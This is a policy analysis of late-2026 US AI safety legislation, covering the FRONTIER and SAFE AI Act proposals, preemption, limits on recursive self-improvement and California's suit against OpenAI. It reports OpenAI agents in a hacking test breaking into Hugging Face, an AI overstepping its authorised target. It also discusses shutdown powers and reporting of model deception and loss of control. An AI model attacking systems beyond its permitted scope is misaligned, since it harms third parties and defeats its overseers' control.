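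A committee could subpoena the results of the audits that companies promised in the White House accord; otherwise, companies could keep those results private. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects subpoenas early in the new year but warns that they are hard to enforce, so committees and companies usually negotiate.

### The votes Democrats still lack

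Democrats would need five Republican votes to end a filibuster if they had 55 senators, or four if they had 56, which Hashim thought possible on the morning after the election. Josh Hawley is the Republican most likely to join them on safety rules, since he has his own bill for mandatory testing.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By WilmerHale's count, 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives would have to join all the Democrats.

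Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He predicts that it will require developers to meet strict safety rules and get their strongest models tested and approved, and that it will displace less state law. He thinks the defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump, and that Trump may blame his advisers for it and replace some of them. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition because they don't want to upset Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2029.

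This timetable looks optimistic. Trump called the AI danger a hoax in September, and many of the remaining Republican senators come from safe states and may fear a primary challenger loyal to Trump more than a Democrat. Democrats are also divided. Two days after Hashim's forecast, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party had won "in huge numbers, but with little consensus" and would probably fracture under pressure to deliver results before 2028.

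Representative Lori Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to provide them.

The election also weakened the trade that earlier bills depended on. Cruz's Senate draft offered Democrats federal safety powers in return for preemption. Democrats can now demand the safety powers and refuse preemption, but they still have to offer something to Trump and the four or five Republicans they need. Most Republicans in this dispute have asked for preemption, so some version of it may return during negotiations even if Democrats leave it out of their opening proposals.

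### Preemption in the lame-duck session

Republicans still controlled both chambers in November and December, so the lame-duck session was their last chance to pass preemption on favorable terms. If Congress had passed a ban on state AI laws in December 2026, the new Democratic majorities could not easily have repealed it, because Trump could have vetoed the repeal until he left office in January 2029.

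By early December, no text for a moratorium or other preemption measure seems to have become public, either for the defense bill (NDAA) or as a separate bill. The public argument about AI in the defense bill was about computer chips. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of planned investigations, connects a statement Jeffries made about the chipmaker Nvidia on 23 November with export control legislation in the bill.

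Someone may still have tried. In 2025, House leaders and the White House negotiated over preemption in the defense bill for about two weeks without publishing a text, and negotiators can add a provision until they settle the final version. But getting the votes was no easier than in 2025. Senate Democrats still had enough members for a filibuster, and they had less reason to compromise because their position would improve in a few weeks.

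On 7 December, Smith (2026) predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The two can coexist if the federal standard sets a minimum that states may exceed, as in both House plans released in November.

### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan published a section-by-section summary of the new FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full bill text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The revision would make the July bill's federal standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. It would also guarantee access for outside evaluators, let the government issue corrective orders backed by penalties, create an Office of AI Security and expand safety incident reporting.

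The July bill would have permanently displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A federal floor would leave those laws in force and let states pass stricter ones. This would answer several objections to the July bill. The public would keep state protections while waiting for federal audits, which could take 18 months or more to begin. If a commerce secretary had no interest in enforcing the federal rules, as Mowshowitz feared, states could still enforce their own.

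Keeping stronger state laws would also limit the consequences if a court struck down the federal rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, called it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive judicial review. If a court had struck down the federal duties but kept the preemption clause, neither the states nor the federal government could have required the reports and audits.

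In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had asked Senate leaders for "a strong floor" that preserved the states' right to add regulations. The coalition ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It also wanted independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government.

A floor would leave companies with some duplicated work. A developer whose model weights were stolen, for instance, might have to report the theft separately to the Commerce Department, New York and California. States can reduce this duplication themselves, as California can under SB 53, which allows it to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of requiring a separate report. A floor would also do nothing to limit differences in how states want companies to handle a risk, which would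 cost companies more than differences in paperwork.

**Access for evaluators.** An auditor who sees only the documents a company chooses may miss a problem that the company's engineers discuss every day. Guaranteed access would make this less likely, but it would not by itself let the auditor publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought control over what their outside evaluators publish.

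**Corrective orders.** The July bill would let the commerce secretary stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. With corrective orders, the government could also require companies to fix less urgent problems. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's filters miss four in ten requests for help with a dangerous virus, but the model isn't yet good enough at biology to cause a disaster. The government might have trouble proving that the risk was imminent, but it could order the company to improve the filters before releasing a more capable model. Such orders would make the bill more binding, although the government would still need a standard for when a filter is good enough.

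**The Office of AI Security.** In July, the sponsors put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of most of the work of running the law. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another commentary on the July bill, pointed out that the only basis for the position was a single line in the definitions. A proper office would be an improvement if Congress also gave it money and staff, but it would still be part of an administration that prefers self-regulation, at least until 2029.

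The July bill's incident reporting rules covered theft of a model's weights or unauthorized access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows why this list may be too short. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked the platform. The attack did not cause a catastrophe, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as a loss of control, and a company's lawyers could argue that agents told to hack had just hacked the wrong target. A wider definition that covered any unauthorized break-in by a model could remove that argument.

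It is unclear whether Jay Obernolte, the July bill's lead sponsor, supports the revision. All six sponsors released the July version together, but Trahan's office issued the November summary and called it "her updated" act. To support the revision, Obernolte would have to give up one of the bill's original purposes. The sponsors promised in their July summary to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and a federal floor would not make standards uniform.

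Trahan will need Obernolte less in the new House, where Democrats can pass a bill on their own. But a bill that starts with three Republican sponsors has a better chance of attracting Republican senators, so losing him could hurt the bill in the Senate. She will have to reintroduce it in January either way, because bills that have not become law expire at the end of each Congress.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

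On the same day, Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Outsiders would check the developers' work.

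Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" and said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Seven weeks earlier, Trump had praised the accord's signatories for promising to police themselves.

Maloy's support is probably more important for the bill's chances. She said it would leave room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", which gives Republicans a conservative reason to vote for a floor. Republican governors and attorneys general made a similar argument against the 2025 moratorium. Democrats may not have to give up state laws to win Republican votes if four or five Republican senators agree with her, though one House member's support is not much evidence that they will.

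The outline would also give the government what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". The July FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders only for an imminent catastrophic risk. If Jacobs's phrase became the legal test, the government could perhaps act against a model that was breaking into hospital computers, even if nobody expected dozens of deaths. But sponsors often describe bills loosely in press releases, and the final test could be narrower.

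Writing the test will be difficult. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, sensibly argues that a shutdown law needs to settle what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone had tested the procedure. A company might be able to switch off a chatbot in minutes but need hours to stop thousands of agents already working for its customers, and it is better to learn this in a drill than in an emergency. The sponsors promised due process for companies, which could include a hearing soon after an order.

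| | July FRONTIER Act | Trahan's November revision | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter state laws | Displaced on publishing risk information, audits and incident reports | Stand | Stand |
| Main new power over companies | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Corrective orders with penalties | Emergency power against a serious and immediate danger |
| Known Republican sponsors | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin | None confirmed | Maloy |
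| Stage on 19 November | Introduced in the House | Summary released, text to follow | Outline released, text to follow |

A floor clause would not automatically settle disagreements between federal and state officials over a particular model. Suppose the commerce secretary examines a model and decides not to stop it, and California then asks a court to stop it. The developer could argue, as the carmaker did in *Geier*, that the state was interfering with a federal decision. The sponsors of both bills could prevent that argument by adding that a federal decision not to act is not an approval and does not limit the states.

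Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking experts' advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. The sponsors could introduce a separate bill in the new Congress or combine it with Trahan's, since the two plans have the same basic structure.

### Limits on AI that improves itself

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger powers on 30 November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", a sequel to his September essay on slowing down. His main proposal is a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic has already adopted its own version, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to a newsletter commentary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

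A fixed wait adds proportionally more delay as AI research gets faster. Suppose a model needs 60 days to help build its successor. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days, or by about a quarter. If AI later cuts the work to 7 days, the same wait triples the cycle to 21 days. The rule would therefore slow companies little at first and most when people had the least time to check each new model. It would do less good if a company didn't use the 14 days for testing.

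Amodei also proposed rules for the period before release. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they started training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they licensed, would test for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. If a model reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards, the government could block a training run as well as a release.

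Parekh describes this as close to a license to train, and notes that the government could use the power even without an imminent risk. This power would go well beyond the July FRONTIER Act. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The power would be difficult to use in practice because an agency would have to judge a model's abilities before training had finished, and those abilities can be hard to predict.

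He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That would allow a narrow ceiling, perhaps on the handling of weapons information, where the case for federal control is strongest. He also wants companies that comply with the rules to remain liable for harm their products cause. Anthropic may find it easier than some rivals to meet rules based on its own practices, which is a reason for lawmakers to examine the details. But self-interest does not fully explain the proposal, because a power to block training would apply to Anthropic too.

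Hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how far AI exceeds human abilities. According to Parekh, they didn't propose a role for government or a way to enforce the limits. The two companies therefore agree more about the danger than about what Congress should do.

Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than Amodei. In November he told Reason that a ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The ban would be narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act he had introduced with Bernie Sanders, but still hard to define. Irwin and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research. A literal ban could outlaw much of this work, including an engineer's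 use of a coding assistant. Banning only AI that improves itself without human direction would be more practical, but companies could avoid the ban by having someone approve each step without really checking it. A waiting period is easier to enforce because an inspector can check dates.

### Which committee would write the law

Senators also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, preferred a joint committee of the House and Senate. Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected to creating a new committee.

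Cruz and Wyden disagree about much else, but a new committee could take over work from both of their committees. Cruz leads the Republicans on Commerce, which handles most AI bills in the Senate. Wyden is the senior Democrat on Finance and has been investigating the administration's approval of AI chip sales to China.

The case for a new committee is that AI now falls under too many existing ones. The House sent the July FRONTIER Act to two committees. In the Senate, the bills from Hawley and Warner would between them rely on the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA, and a different committee oversees each. A single committee with expert staff could compare the three approaches instead of leaving each existing committee to defend its own agency.

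The committee's powers would matter more than its name. Joint committees usually study a subject and cannot send bills to the floor, so Van Hollen's committee might produce good research and leave the existing committees to write the law. Congress made an exception in 1946 for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could write bills. It gained expertise, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A Senate select committee could also write bills if the Senate gave it that power.

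Setting up either kind of committee takes time, because members would have to agree on its powers, choose who sits on it and hire staff. That would make a law in the first few months of 2027 even less likely. Cantwell already has a framework for frontier AI and is in line to lead a committee that can act on it. The existing committees are probably the better choice for a first safety law, and a new one could later oversee how the law works.

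### California sues OpenAI

California had already sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Florida had gone to court earlier to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, so the company now faces cases from a Democratic and a Republican state.

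The claim in California's suit resembles the "duty of care" in the unfinished Senate draft. If the state wins, a court will have decided that a developer must take reasonable precautions when it tests dangerous abilities, even though Congress never passed such a rule. Other developers would probably test more carefully to avoid similar suits. But a court can act only on the case before it, usually long after the incident, and it has no staff to test the next model. OpenAI may also argue that the attack did little lasting damage.

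The suit shows why the wording of a federal law matters even to states that have passed few AI laws. The 2025 moratorium might have blocked such a suit if a court had treated the suit as an attempt to regulate an AI model. The July FRONTIER Act would have preserved generally applicable laws, and a federal floor would protect the states' powers even more clearly.

Two days after the suit, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory state safety standards and stronger oversight. They include an emergency shutdown power, according to Bureau of AI, but the legislature would have to turn them into law. In Just Security, a law and policy journal, David Rubenstein argued that states should act while Congress waits. His argument is stronger while Trump can veto federal rules, because a state that waits for Congress may have to wait until 2029. It is weaker for tasks such as testing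 a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, since no state has the federal laboratories' expertise.

Companies also have to consider how state officials will interpret their promises to the White House. WilmerHale advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. An attorney general could compare a company's promise of "robust" controls with documents that a congressional committee obtained, and use any contradiction as evidence in a consumer protection suit.
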